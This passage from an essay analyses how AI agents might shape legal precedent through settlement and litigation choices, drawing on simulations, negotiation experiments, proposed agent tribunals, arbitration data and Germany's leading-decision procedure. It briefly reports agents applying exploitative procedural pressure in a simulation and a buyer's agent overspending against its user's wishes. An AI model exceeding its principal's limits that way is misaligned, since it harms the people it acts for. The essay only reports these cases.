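*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case that did not involve AI agents, also ended before an appeals court could rule on the main question. Three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train its models. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, and so needed no permission, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

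The settlement meant that the authors would not appeal against the ruling on training, which Anthropic had won and had reason to protect. But the potential damages could explain the settlement even if Anthropic gave no thought to precedent. American copyright law normally allows a court to award at least $750 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For 500,000 works, the total would be between $375 million and $75 billion. Few companies would risk the upper end of that range in front of a jury. The case also fits the remark Galanter quoted about how readily class actions settle.

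Internal documents would be better evidence that a company wanted to avoid precedent, for example if they showed that it had chosen which claims to pay by their likely effect on the law. Payments well above what a claimant could have won at trial could also be evidence, though a company might pay that much just to avoid publicity. It would be harder to find another explanation if a company offered a claimant extra money to join it in asking a court to erase a ruling.

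## Simulated litigation and bargaining: what a stronger AI agent gains

Human lawyers advised Amazon and Character Technologies on what to fight and what to settle. If AI agents take over that work, the repeat player's advantage could grow, because a wealthy company can buy a better agent and use it in thousands of disputes. The advantage could also shrink, because people who could never afford a lawyer would have a competent agent. Researchers have tested parts of both possibilities, but none of their experiments includes a tribunal whose rulings bind later cases, so any conclusions about precedent are inferences.

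### Lawsuits between programs

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates a simplified lawsuit between two programs, one playing the claimant and the other the defendant. Each chooses from 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion, asking the judge to penalise the other side or offering to settle. Software applies the procedural rules and adds up each side's costs. Some moves temporarily block others. For example, a bankruptcy filing stops motions and document requests for 60 turns. The judge is modelled as a set of probabilities. The permissive judge has a grant rate of 65% and seldom imposes penalties, while the strict judge has a grant rate of 35% and often imposes them.

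Badhe compared four kinds of agent. The win rates count a settlement as half a win.

| How the agent chooses its moves | Win rate | Exploit score, permissive judge | Exploit score, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error over 300 practice cases | 74% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Learns which broad tactic works, then asks GPT-4o for a move | 57% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Asks GPT-4o directly | 43% | 10.9 | 10.4 |
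| Follows simple hand-written rules | 25% | 23.2 | 25.1 |

The exploit score measures how much pressure an agent applies through procedure. It has four weighted parts:

- the opponent's fees divided by the agent's own (weight 0.35)
- the burden on the opponent divided by one plus the agent's own burden (0.25)
- settlement offers made with a weak case (0.25)
- a part that falls when the judge penalises the agent (0.15)

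Badhe flags any score of 0.6 or more, which is a low threshold. Two evenly matched agents with equal fees and equally heavy burdens would each get almost 0.6 from the first two parts of the score alone.

Some agents found sequences of permitted moves that wore the opponent down, such as repeated, moderate document requests with settlement offers in between. But the agents that won most often had the lowest exploit scores, so procedural pressure did not reliably win cases.

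The simulation does not settle which agent is best. In a second ranking, based on games between all four, the trial-and-error agent ranked level with the agent using hand-written rules, far behind the other two. Badhe explains that this ranking rewards an agent for staying close to most opponents. The trial-and-error agent had also practised only against the hand-written rules, so it may have learned to beat one weak opponent. Badhe writes that stricter penalties reliably lower exploit scores, but his averages across all the agents barely change, rising from 24.6 with the most lenient setting to 25.7 with the harshest.

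Badhe acknowledges that LegalSim's rules are coarse and that he has not checked the results against real court data. The simulation also doesn't model precedent. An agent can cite a legal authority, but this affects only the current case, and the judge never changes, so no agent can litigate to shape the rules for later cases.

The results are still relevant to the cost of a dispute. In the earlier arithmetic, a householder had a claim worth 10 and a trial cost her almost nothing. Suppose the property firm's agent can raise her costs to 5. If her chance of winning is 0.7, the least she will accept falls from 7 to 2. But she will also drop any claim with a chance below 0.5, and those are the claims the firm wanted to fight. The firm therefore settles cheaply but gets no precedents. To play for rules, its agents would have to raise the householder's costs when her case was strong and keep them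 low when it was weak.

### The price of a weaker agent

*LegalSim* compares ways of choosing moves, while other experiments compare stronger and weaker language models. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), one model played the buyer of a real consumer product and another played the seller. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that buyers with the weaker agent paid around 2% more than when the agents were equally capable. Sellers with the weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit. The two percentages are not directly comparable because a small change in price can be a large share of a seller's profit.

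In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees told Claude which of their belongings they wanted to sell and what they wanted to buy. Their agents then bargained without consulting them. Anthropic ran this market four times in December 2025. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000.

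People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, or 12 to 13% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The estimated price differences may be too large, since Anthropic could only compare deals the agents chose to make, and Opus may have found better opportunities.

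The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as the others did (4.06 versus 4.05, where 4 meant an even deal). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. If householders were equally unaware, they would have little reason to demand better agents or complain about a poor settlement.

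### Better models and better instructions

A firm could also gain an advantage by writing better instructions for the same model. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write one playbook for an agent buying a used Toyota and another for an agent selling one. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked and earned a bonus based on what their agents gained.

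The prompts explained about 63% of the variation in results, and participants' measured characteristics explained about 17%. Switching to a better model made little difference. According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026), results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. The abstract uses the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent well. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk about the paper, adds that the variation may shrink as developers train agents specifically to negotiate.

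Anthropic found nearly the opposite. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices, after adjusting for their higher asking prices. Anthropic acknowledges in its footnotes that this is in tension with the work by Imas and colleagues. The difference may come from the instructions. Anthropic's participants gave an interview of less than ten minutes, and the test compared only aggressive instructions with the rest, whereas the car traders wrote and tested whole strategies. The gap between Opus and Haiku may also have been wider than that between the models Imas and colleagues compared.

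A competition at MIT suggests why telling an agent to be tough may not help. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 people wrote instructions for agents, which then took part in 180,098 negotiations. Agents with more dominant instructions claimed more value when they reached a deal, but they reached fewer deals. Warmer agents earned fewer points per deal but did better overall because fewer of their negotiations broke down.

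When those negotiations broke down, the parties made no deal, but a breakdown in a legal dispute could lead to a ruling. The property firm might therefore use warm instructions when a householder had a strong claim and dominant ones when she had a weak claim. This is an inference. The strategy would need only one good model and two sets of instructions, which the firm could copy to all its agents.

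### Settlement money and legal rules

These experiments are most relevant to the terms of a settlement. When a householder has a 0.7 chance of winning, she and the firm can settle anywhere between 7 and 47. A stronger agent might get the firm a settlement near 7, while equal agents might agree on 27. Because the claim settles in both cases, the tribunal makes no rule, and later householders are in the same position either way.

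The indirect effect could still be large. In the earlier example, the firm gained twice as much per claim, on average, when it could settle for the least each householder would accept as when the two sides split the benefit equally. A better bargaining agent could therefore double the reward for playing for rules without changing any precedents.

Stronger agents on both sides might also miss fewer settlements. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested models of different strengths in supply-chain bargaining. The flagship models achieved about 99% of the possible joint gains, while the weakest group achieved about 91%. If this carries over to legal disputes, fewer strong claims would reach a tribunal through failed bargaining. A better agent could then get the householder more money but make a useful precedent less likely.

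### Cheaper trials

AI may also make trials cheaper. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, uses a standard model of settlement to work out the effect. If Quincy sues Genevieve for J, they can agree on a settlement S when

P_Q J − C_Q ≤ S ≤ P_G J + C_G

where P_Q and P_G are their own estimates of Quincy's chance of winning, and C_Q and C_G are their trial costs. Suppose J is 10, Quincy thinks his chance is 0.7 and Genevieve thinks it is 0.5. If a trial costs each of them 2, any payment from 5 to 7 suits both. If AI cuts the cost to 0.5 each, Quincy wants at least 6.5 and Genevieve will pay at most 5.5, so they go to trial.

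Thompson expects cheaper litigation to speed up changes in tort law, which covers accidents and other civil wrongs between people who often have no contract. He relies on Rubin and Priest's theory that inefficient rules are litigated more often, so courts would replace them sooner. He finds the effect on contract disputes uncertain, because AI also helps lawyers write fuller contracts that leave less to dispute. A householder has no contract with the firm whose agents pester her, so her claim would resemble a tort claim.

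In Thompson's example, both litigants have a stake in the rule because it decides which of them is liable for future accidents. The litigant who would pay more to prevent accidents has more reason to challenge it. A householder who expects only one dispute has no such stake, and Rubin expected precedents to favor a party when only that party has a continuing interest in the rule. Cheaper trials might therefore also make precedent shift toward that party faster. The table applies different trial costs to the earlier example, in which only the firm cares about precedent.

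| Trial cost to each side | Share of claims that get a ruling | Share of rulings that claimants win |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | No rulings |
| 3 | 17% | About 39% |
| 1 | 39% | About 30% |
| Almost 0 | 50% | 25% |

As trials get cheaper, householders pursue even their weakest claims, which they used to drop, and the firm willingly fights them. More people get a hearing, but the rulings are more one-sided in the firm's favor.

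Cheap filing could also overwhelm a tribunal. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of job applications, which have become so easy to submit that employers receive far more than they used to. The evidence from courts is less clear. A November 2026 article listed by Stanford HAI tracks the rise of generative AI in four US state courts, but according to its title, a flood is hard to prove. A long backlog might push parties to settle, as in the overloaded courts Galanter described, and the firm would then have more control over which claims reach a ruling.

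### One policy for thousands of disputes

A firm whose agents handled all its disputes would have a record of each one in a common format and could search those records for the best test case. Dutz and colleagues showed that this search takes little computing in a simple setting. A human legal department might have to read thousands of files to find the same case.

Better prediction would also help the firm choose cases, even if householders' predictions improved just as much. In the earlier example, claimants won about 30% of rulings when both sides were too optimistic, and accurate predictions would bring that back to 25%. If only the firm's predictions improved, it would have the advantage that Hylton attributes to the better-informed side. Thompson notes that AI may predict trial outcomes and so change how optimistic the two sides are, but he does not account for this in his forecast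 of more trials.

The firm would also have to get its agents to follow the policy. Unlike Galanter's insurance employees, copies of an AI agent have no careers to protect, but they can still disobey. Stanford HAI describes a buyer's agent that spent $900 on an iPhone when its user had hoped to pay $500. An agent that overpaid for settlements would waste the firm's money, and one that mistakenly fought a strong claim could create a precedent against the firm.

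Another drawback of a uniform policy is that the firm has to write it down. If a tribunal could demand the agents' instructions, it might find one to settle claims likely to produce a bad precedent. Outsiders have no such evidence about the Character Technologies settlements.

### Householders with a shared provider

Householders could gain many of the same advantages if their agents came from one provider. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could draw on millions of transactions, "effectively giving every user the negotiating power of a frequent transactor". The provider could write expert instructions once and copy them to every householder's agent. It would know what the firm had paid other householders and which arguments had worked. Agents can also negotiate for months, because their main cost is computing. The householder would no longer have to spend her evenings pursuing the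 money, though she might still need it soon.

In a stronger version of this argument, the provider could coordinate refusals. If its agents turned down settlements in well-chosen cases, the householders would together become a repeat player. This is Galanter's remedy, without having to organise strangers by hand. The equal-stakes result would then apply, and the firm would lose its advantage in choosing cases.

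How many householders this requires depends on what they stand to lose. Suppose, as before, that a permissive rule is worth 100 to the firm and costs all future householders 150. The table shows what happens to a claim with a 0.7 chance of winning when trials cost almost nothing. The firm will pay up to 47 to settle the claim.

| Share of future householders in the pool | Least the pool will accept | Outcome |
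|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | Settlement |
| Half | 37 | Settlement |
| Three quarters | 52 | Trial |
| All | 67 | Trial |

The pool prefers a trial only if it covers more than two-thirds of future householders. A pool covering half the market can get a larger settlement from the firm, but householders outside the pool get neither the money nor a ruling. A provider with many customers might therefore help them without helping anyone else.

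Even a pool of the right size would need to share its members' records. The firm could require confidentiality in every settlement, so that one householder's agent could not tell another's what it had learned. Members would also have to let the provider use details of their homes, money and health.

The pool would then have to compensate a member who turned down a good offer. If the firm offers her 40 for a claim worth 7 to her at trial, she loses 33 by refusing. When the pool covers everyone, a trial is worth 60 to the others, so they can afford to make up her loss. They would need to agree on this in advance, perhaps by paying into a fund that guarantees each member the value of any offer she refuses. Without such a fund, the householder with the best test case would have the strongest reason to leave. She may have a right to do so, since American lawyers must let their clients decide whether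 to settle, and an AI provider might have to do the same.

The provider's own interests are harder to deal with. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring to a platform from agents the platform supplies. The supplied agents are convenient but may steer users towards what suits the platform. If the property firm gave householders a free agent to handle its offers, the agent would be unlikely to organise a refusal. An independent provider could have the same conflict of interest if it also sold agents to the firm, as a general AI company might. The firm would probably pay far more than any one householder, and the provider might itself want permissive rules for agents.

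Existing proposals for dealing with unequal agents only partly address this. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions a basic service for everyone and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. A basic service could get a householder a fairer price, but it would not give her a reason to care about precedent. Matching agents by ability works less well for disputes than for sales, because a buyer can go elsewhere but a householder can't choose whose agent harasses her.

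No experiment has yet tested a pool of this kind. Researchers could extend LegalSim by letting each ruling change the next case and giving one side thousands of disputes. They could then compare householders who act alone with those who share a provider, and see whether members stay in the pool when the firm makes them generous individual offers.

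## A proposed court for AI agents, and an ombudsman without precedent

None of those experiments included a tribunal whose rulings guide later rulings. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes one in detail, as part of a proposed separation of powers for AI agents. Some agents would write the terms of each job, others would carry it out, and a third branch would check the work and decide disputes. Ruan calls the court in this third branch the Judicial DAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a body whose members vote through software on a blockchain, a shared record that no single member can alter.

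Ruan belongs to the NetX Foundation, which promotes the blockchain the court would run on. The working paper, dated March 2026, has not been peer-reviewed, and its example dispute is invented. It is useful evidence of what a designer would build, but not of how the court would perform.

### A complaint about a blocked payment

In the example, a bank's AI agents process 847 international payments worth €47.3 million. One agent holds back a payment of €340,000 to a Brazilian commodity trader because it found an unfavorable press report from March 2023 about the company. The bank requires the agent to flag any company with such a report in the past 36 months, even if the company has since fixed the problem. The trader is a non-principal because the agent acts for the bank.

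Three days later, the trader's lawyer complains to the bank that the report is out of date. The bank's compliance team opens a dispute, and the Judicial DAO appoints three people to decide it within 72 hours. One is a compliance officer from the bank itself, one is a neutral examiner, and one is a specialist authorised by Singapore's financial regulator.

On the second day, software retrieves a log of the agent's reasoning, which shows that it relied on the 36-month rule. On the third day, the panel finds that the agent applied the rule correctly but that the rule is stricter than Singapore's regulations require. It votes 3–0 to release the money and recommends an exception for companies that have dealt with the problem. (A month later, the press report would have been too old to count, and this dispute would never have arisen.)

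After the ruling, the bank reviews the recommended exception for 48 hours and adopts it for its own future payments once it passes automated checks and a human board approves it. Meanwhile, a registry stores the ruling with the panel's reasons, the rule the panel criticised and the change it recommended. Later panels can search the registry when they decide similar disputes about any company's agents.

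### How much force a stored ruling has

Stored rulings would probably work as precedents, although Ruan writes only that later panels "may retrieve" them. Another proposed institution would check panels for "inconsistent application of precedent across similar cases", so a panel that ignored a stored ruling could expect criticism. *Governance by Design* (2026) also calls for a precedent registry to keep interpretation consistent, along with appeals and a human oversight panel.

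The stored reasons would make steering harder than it was in the model by Dutz and colleagues, where the lower court saw only outcomes. A later panel could see that the first one objected to the missing exception, not to the 36 months. But the registry can store only the rulings that panels make, so its contents also depend on who can start or stop a case.

### Starting and stopping a case

In the example, the trader's lawyer complains to the bank, and the bank brings in the Judicial DAO. If the property firm had the bank's role, householders would need the firm's help to get a ruling against it.

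Ruan also proposes a prosecuting institution that would gather evidence and bring its own cases. It could take up a householder's complaint and would have no reason to accept the firm's money. But a prosecutor that wanted to win might choose shocking conduct at 0.9 over borderline conduct at 0.5, and an early ruling at 0.9 protects householders much less than one at 0.5. A tribunal could avoid depending on others to choose its cases by picking them itself, as Meta's Oversight Board does.

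Standing in the system depends on membership. Members include people who own agents, publish software skills for them or operate parts of the system. A member's category can affect the right to appeal. A householder who deals with the firm's agents without an agent of her own does not obviously fit any of these categories.

Ruan does not mention settlement in the example or in the account of the judicial institutions. If the bank had released the €340,000 on the first day, there would probably have been no panel and no stored ruling, and the next company with an old press report would have had to start again. The system would log what agents say to each other when they negotiate jobs, so it might record a settlement between two agents, but not one that two lawyers reached by phone. Ruan doesn't say whether the registry would list settled disputes.

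A 3.5% levy on the rewards for each job funds the court, and it goes to the Judicial DAO whether or not anyone complains. In Ruan's example, which mentions no filing fee, the levy raises 166.25 tokens from one morning's work. Free hearings would help people with small claims, but they would not make the rulings less one-sided.

*Accord* (2026), a design for arbitration on a blockchain, instead charges whoever files the dispute. It also lets anyone appeal by paying a fee and posting a bond. A larger panel hears the appeal, so seven jurors might review a decision made by three. An association of householders could appeal in a case between other parties if it heard about the ruling and could afford the bond.

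A wealthy firm might also bypass the judges by influencing the rules directly. Participants in Ruan's system gain votes on its rules by locking up tokens, so a richer participant can have more votes. Ruan proposes one institution to watch for concentrated voting power and another to disclose which participants vote together. Neither would examine which disputes a firm settles, though the same kind of disclosure could cover settlements.

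Final appeals go to a board drawn from the NetX Foundation. Ruan concedes that its members could have a financial interest in their decisions and that the caseload could overwhelm them. Ruan suggests adding outside members and requiring members with a conflict of interest to step aside.

### When both sides want the same rule

The bank's press check exists partly to keep money away from criminals. The trader wanted a looser check, and the bank had some reason to agree, because it could then process more payments with fewer delays. The people the check protects had no part in the dispute, though the specialist authorised by the regulator came closest to representing them.

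Ruan proposes a Civil Rights Ombudsman, but its job is to hear complaints about how the system shares out resources, tasks and influence. *Governance by Design* would give "affected communities" representation in a forum that helps make rules. This would offer some protection against bad codified rules, but not against bad precedents.

The danger is greater when both parties would gain from a rule that burdens someone outside the dispute. Suppose two property firms send agents to the same householder. She has almost agreed to sell to the first firm when the second firm's agents, pressing at 0.5, persuade her to sell to their firm instead. The first firm claims 10 for the lost sale and argues that the second firm used undue pressure.

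The firms have a real disagreement about the 10, but both want their own agents to be free to press at 0.5 in future. Each firm gains 100 in later disputes if the tribunal allows this and loses 100 if the tribunal forbids it. Using the earlier figure of 150 for householders to every 100 for a firm, future householders stand to lose 300 if it is allowed and gain 300 if it is forbidden.

Let p be the first firm's chance of winning its claim. The 10 only moves from one firm to the other, so it cancels out, and their combined expected gain from a trial is 200(1 − p) − 200p, or 200(1 − 2p). They want a ruling when p is below 0.5 and a settlement when it is above. The property firm made the same choice in the original example, but here the claimant is also better off if it loses.

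| Trial cost to each side | Householder against firm | Firm against firm |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 50% of claims get a ruling, and claimants win 25% of rulings | The same |
| 5 | No rulings | 47.5% get a ruling, and claimants win about 24% |
| 20 | No rulings | 40% get a ruling, and claimants win 20% |

A householder drops a claim worth 10 when a trial would cost more than she expects to win. The firms barely care about the 10, because they are paying for the ruling. High costs therefore protect future householders from one-sided rulings in cases like hers, but not in cases between the firms. No householder can upset the firms' plan by refusing to settle, because none is a party to their case.

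The first firm also has little reason to argue well. It could leave out evidence that its rival's agents frightened people, since its own agents may have done the same. The tribunal would see two well-funded opponents with a real disagreement, and might give their case more weight than it would give a dispute in which a householder had no lawyer.

American courts refuse to decide lawsuits that the parties have staged. In *United States v. Johnson* (1943), a tenant sued his landlord at the landlord's request, to challenge wartime rent controls. The tenant had never met the lawyer who appeared for him. The government objected, and the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. A ban on staged lawsuits would not apply to the two property firms, because their dispute over the lost sale is genuine.

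### Notice and an appointed advocate

Ruan's example omits two precautions a tribunal could take before it stored a ruling as precedent. The tribunal could publish the question in advance, without the parties' confidential details, and invite comments from anyone the answer would affect. It could also appoint and pay an advocate to argue for those people.

Notice alone would probably achieve little. A householder whom no agent has yet contacted is unlikely to read tribunal announcements. Her own AI agent could read them all cheaply, but she would still have to pay for a proper response to a case that might never affect her. The advocate would prepare one response on everyone's behalf.

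Suppose an advocate raises the claimant's chance of winning by 0.2 in every dispute between the two firms, and trials cost almost nothing. The firms would then want a ruling only when the original chance was below 0.3. The share of claims that get a ruling would fall from 50% to 30%, and claimants would win 35% of the rulings instead of 25%. The advocate would protect householders partly by winning and partly by discouraging the firms from seeking rulings. But if the firms can still settle, the tribunal would make fewer rules, and nobody would know whether conduct at 0.5 was allowed.

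An advocate who charges 20 for a dispute over 10 can be worth the expense, because the rule is worth 300 to future householders. The tribunal could limit the expense by appointing advocates only in cases that will set a precedent. It could pay them from a levy like Ruan's, so that the firms with the most agents would contribute the most.

Other drawbacks would be harder to reduce. A panel with a 72-hour deadline has no time to collect comments, and waiting several weeks would hurt a company whose payment is stuck. The parties would have to let a stranger see some of their evidence. Householders also disagree, since someone eager to sell may welcome a persistent buyer while a frail neighbour dreads the next message. The advocate would have to choose between them, with no client to give instructions or find someone better. And if the tribunal chose advocates case by case, the advocates might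 avoid annoying the people who could appoint them again.

### Written clauses and settled tests

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA, which relies less on new rulings. An independent registry would tie each AI agent to a person or company responsible for it. The agent would carry written clauses, and software would check each action against them as it happened. A clause could also incorporate the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment.

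If a clause limited the property firm's agent to two contacts a month, the software could block the third message and there would be nothing to dispute. But a person or an AI system would still have to interpret "undue pressure".

Blycha and colleagues mostly decide who is responsible for harm by applying tests that courts settled long ago. The precedents they cite include cases about a cricket ball hit out of the ground and an oil spill in a harbour. Under these tests, a company can't escape liability by saying that nobody could have predicted exactly what its agent would do if the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A property firm can't change which cases established a test, so it has less room to shape the rules in its favour.

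Somebody still has to apply the old tests to new facts. Blycha and colleagues point to a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. The courts have yet to decide what counts as adequate. At least a state government might care more about the rule than about a payment.

AULA could also make a favorable precedent more valuable. If every agent's software took account of a new decision at once, the firm would benefit across thousands of conversations without waiting for lawyers to read the ruling. This is an inference, and it applies equally to a precedent against the firm. Blycha and colleagues list AULA's limits, which include participants outside the framework and the drafting of clauses. A householder with no registered agent would probably be outside the framework.

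### An ombudsman's decisions

A tribunal could also give its decisions no effect beyond the disputes they settle. A win would then not help the firm in later cases, so it would have no reason to overpay to settle strong claims or to fight weak ones for their effect on the law. The two property firms would also gain nothing from a test case.

*Why the "haves" do not necessarily come out ahead* (2010) examines a British "private-Ombudsman" scheme, whose staff handle complaints less formally than a court would. It uses quantitative and qualitative data to assess whether the staff's decisions favored experienced, well-resourced firms, or complainants who were assertive or of high status. It suggests that large organisations find it harder in such schemes to use disputes to shape the rules for later ones, because the standards are usually too loose for one decision to determine the next. But loose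 standards also make staff more likely to rely on rules of thumb.

The study covers only one scheme, and its point about playing for rules is tentative. The rules of thumb might favor complainants who write confidently, though that is a guess. They could also help firms, if staff came to trust a company that always sent a tidy file.

This weakness could be worse in an AI ombudsman. Human staff have different habits, but thousands of copies of one model would probably share theirs. A firm with thousands of disputes could try different arguments and learn which ones worked, without needing a precedent. If the developer later trained the model on the model's own decisions, old results would influence new ones, and the firm would again have a reason to choose its cases. To avoid precedent, a tribunal would therefore have to keep its past decisions out of the training data as well as out of its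 written reasons.

Householders would also lose out, because the ombudsman could allow conduct at 0.5 on Monday and condemn it on Tuesday, and neither they nor the firm would know what was allowed. Publishing the decisions would help householders judge an offer, but people might then start to treat the decisions as precedents, much as Galanter heard that lawyers treated car injury settlements.

### Consumer arbitration

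American consumer arbitration offers better data on how repeat players do when decisions set no precedent. *Empirically Investigating the Source of the Repeat Player Effect in Consumer Arbitration*, a preliminary 2019 draft by Chandrasekher and Horton, covers 14,691 disputes filed with the AAA between 2010 and 2016. About 47% settled and 15% were withdrawn. Arbitrators decided 4,570, or 31%, and consumers won a third of those.

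Most of the 5,034 businesses appeared only once, but 14 appeared more than 100 times each, and consumers faced one of these 14 in 37% of disputes. After adjusting for factors such as the size of the claim and whether the consumer had a lawyer, Chandrasekher and Horton found that a consumer's chance of winning was 21 percentage points lower against one of the 14 than against a business that appeared once. Businesses that appeared 2 to 100 times had no detectable advantage.

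The 14 businesses might do well because they learn from each arbitration, or because they are large and have good lawyers. If experience were the reason, a company should do better in its later cases than in its earlier ones. Chandrasekher and Horton found no such improvement once they compared each company with itself. The advantage therefore seems to come from lasting features of the companies, though Chandrasekher and Horton acknowledge that some firms may have learned what they needed before 2010, or hired lawyers who had.

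As in Albiston's study, the companies may also have settled the strong claims. The 21-point gap covers only disputes that an arbitrator decided, and none of the adjustments accounts for the strength of the consumer's evidence. Either way, removing precedent does not remove a large company's advantage in individual disputes.

Consumers were also 9 percentage points less likely to win when the business had appeared before the same arbitrator in another case. Critics of arbitration have long argued that arbitrators, whom the parties choose and pay, have a financial reason to please companies that will need them again. The figure is consistent with that argument but doesn't prove it, since companies may return to arbitrators who already tend to favor them. A tribunal for AI agents could avoid the problem by assigning its judges at random.

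Arbitration also keeps cases out of court. Each of the 4,570 awards settled a dispute on its merits, but none gave a court the chance to make a rule. A company that puts an arbitration clause in its contracts keeps strong claims against it out of court without having to settle them one by one. It also keeps out weak claims, which could have won it favorable precedents. This suits a company that the law already favors, which wanted no rulings at all in the earlier calculation.

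A householder who has signed nothing has not agreed to arbitrate, but her AI agent might agree for her if it accepts the property firm's terms in order to read an offer.

Chandrasekher and Horton could study these disputes because California requires arbitration providers to publish five years of results, wherever the cases arose. The records list the business, the arbitrator, the winner and the size of the award. A tribunal for AI agents could publish the same information, plus the terms of settlements, without giving its decisions any force in later cases.

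## Germany's leading decision procedure: ruling after the parties settle

Germany has tried to make it harder for parties to choose which cases set precedents, rather than avoid one-sided precedents by setting none, as an ombudsman does. Since 31 October 2024, its highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, has been able to answer a question of law even after the parties have ended the appeal that raised it.

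### Appeals that ended before a ruling

Germans with the same complaint against a company often sue separately. Many have done so over the diesel emissions scandal, and others over unlawful terms in gym, insurance and bank contracts. These lawsuits mostly depend on the same few questions, which lower courts have to work through repeatedly until the Federal Court of Justice answers them. According to the German government's draft of the new law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines Leitentscheidungsverfahrens beim Bundesgerichtshof* (2023), parties could prevent the court from answering by withdrawing the appeal, either as a tactic or because they had settled.

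Parliament had already tried to stop this. Since January 2014, a party that hears the judges at the oral hearing and expects to lose has needed its opponent's consent to withdraw. A company that concedes the claim also can't avoid a reasoned judgment unless the claimant agrees to request a judgment based on the concession. But as Weber explains, the opponent often cares only about their own result. A one-shotter who has just received a good offer has no reason to block the withdrawal.

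The 2014 reform also left parties free to withdraw before the hearing. According to a Bundestag paper on the diesel lawsuits, two appeals to the Federal Court of Justice ended this way in early 2019, presumably after settlements that were good for the car buyers. The paper contains an allegation, which no court has confirmed, that Volkswagen was deliberately avoiding appeal rulings. If so, this only delayed a ruling until May 2020, when the court decided against Volkswagen. By then the scandal was more than four years old, and some buyers had probably settled or given up without knowing how strong their claims were.

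### From designation to leading decision

Suppose thousands of members sue a gym chain over the same contract term, and one who lost in the lower courts appeals to the Federal Court of Justice. Under the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Leitentscheidungsverfahrens beim Bundesgerichtshof* (2024), her appeal qualifies if it raises questions of law whose answers matter to many other proceedings. The law sets no fixed threshold for "many" (Norton Rose Fulbright, *The new leading decision procedure in Germany's Federal Court of Justice*). Bitkom (2023), the digital industry's association, thought the word too vague and asked how the court would find out about cases in the lower courts. If several appeals qualify, the court is supposed to choose one that raises as many of the open questions as possible.

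The court can designate her appeal once the gym chain has replied to it, or a month after the chain received her grounds of appeal. The designation sets out the facts and the questions, and the court has to publish it.

If the parties continue the appeal, the court gives an ordinary judgment. If they settle, or the appellant withdraws, the court declares the appeal over but still answers the questions it has already published, in what the Act calls a leading decision. It holds no hearing, and its reasons may cover only those questions.

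The leading decision doesn't affect the settlement, so the member keeps whatever the chain paid her. It doesn't formally bind other courts either, and the government describes it as guidance on how the court would have ruled. But even an ordinary judgment of the Federal Court of Justice doesn't normally bind German courts in other people's cases. They usually follow it anyway, because the higher court would probably overturn them if they didn't. A leading decision is therefore a precedent in the sense that people expect later courts to follow it.

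Meanwhile, lower courts may pause other cases that depend on the same questions. The government's draft allowed this only if both parties agreed. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, objected that at least one side would usually refuse for tactical reasons. The government kept the condition so that people could get a quick decision if they preferred one. A Bundestag committee then removed it. Under the final Act, a party can prevent the pause only by showing weighty reasons, though after a year it can ask the court to resume.

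The Act doesn't apply in the labour courts. The government's reason was that parties there, unlike those in the civil courts, did not end mass cases to prevent rulings. That doesn't rule out the effect Albiston described in American family leave law, where employers could settle strong claims one at a time, so a court would have no mass case to notice.

### The Facebook case

The court used its new power on the day the Act came into force, in a case about data taken from Facebook. Between January 2018 and September 2019, unknown people had entered random phone numbers into Facebook's contact-import tool to find out whose they were. In April 2021, the data of about 533 million users appeared online. One of them, a German, had hidden his number from other users but had kept a default setting that let anyone who entered it find his profile. A court in Bonn awarded him €250. The appeal court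 in Cologne dismissed his whole claim, and he appealed again.

The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) had 25 other appeals about the same incident, according to the order designating his case for a leading decision, *Leitentscheidungsverfahren zu Ansprüchen aufgrund eines Scraping-Vorfalls bei Facebook* (2024). Several thousand more cases were waiting in the lower courts, and a Stuttgart court had counted over 6,000 nationwide in 2023. The order listed five sets of questions, including whether Facebook's tool and its default setting broke European data protection law, and whether merely losing control of one's data counts as harm and how much compensation that would deserve.

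The judges had not consulted the parties before designating the case. They explained that a duty to consult would undermine the Act's purpose of getting a quick answer despite withdrawals and settlements. Consulting the parties would presumably have given them time to end the appeal before the designation.

The court had already lost several chances to rule. Wichering (2024) reports that claimants withdrew two appeals shortly before a hearing planned for 8 October, and that a third, due for hearing on 11 November, ended the same way. The designated case went ahead and ended in an ordinary judgment, so the court never had to issue a leading decision (*Das Leitentscheidungsverfahren*, 2025). The judgment of 18 November partly overturned the Cologne ruling, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Federal Court of Justice decision in lawsuit concerning scraping complex*. The judges held that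 losing control of personal data can itself count as harm, and suggested that about €100 in compensation might be appropriate.

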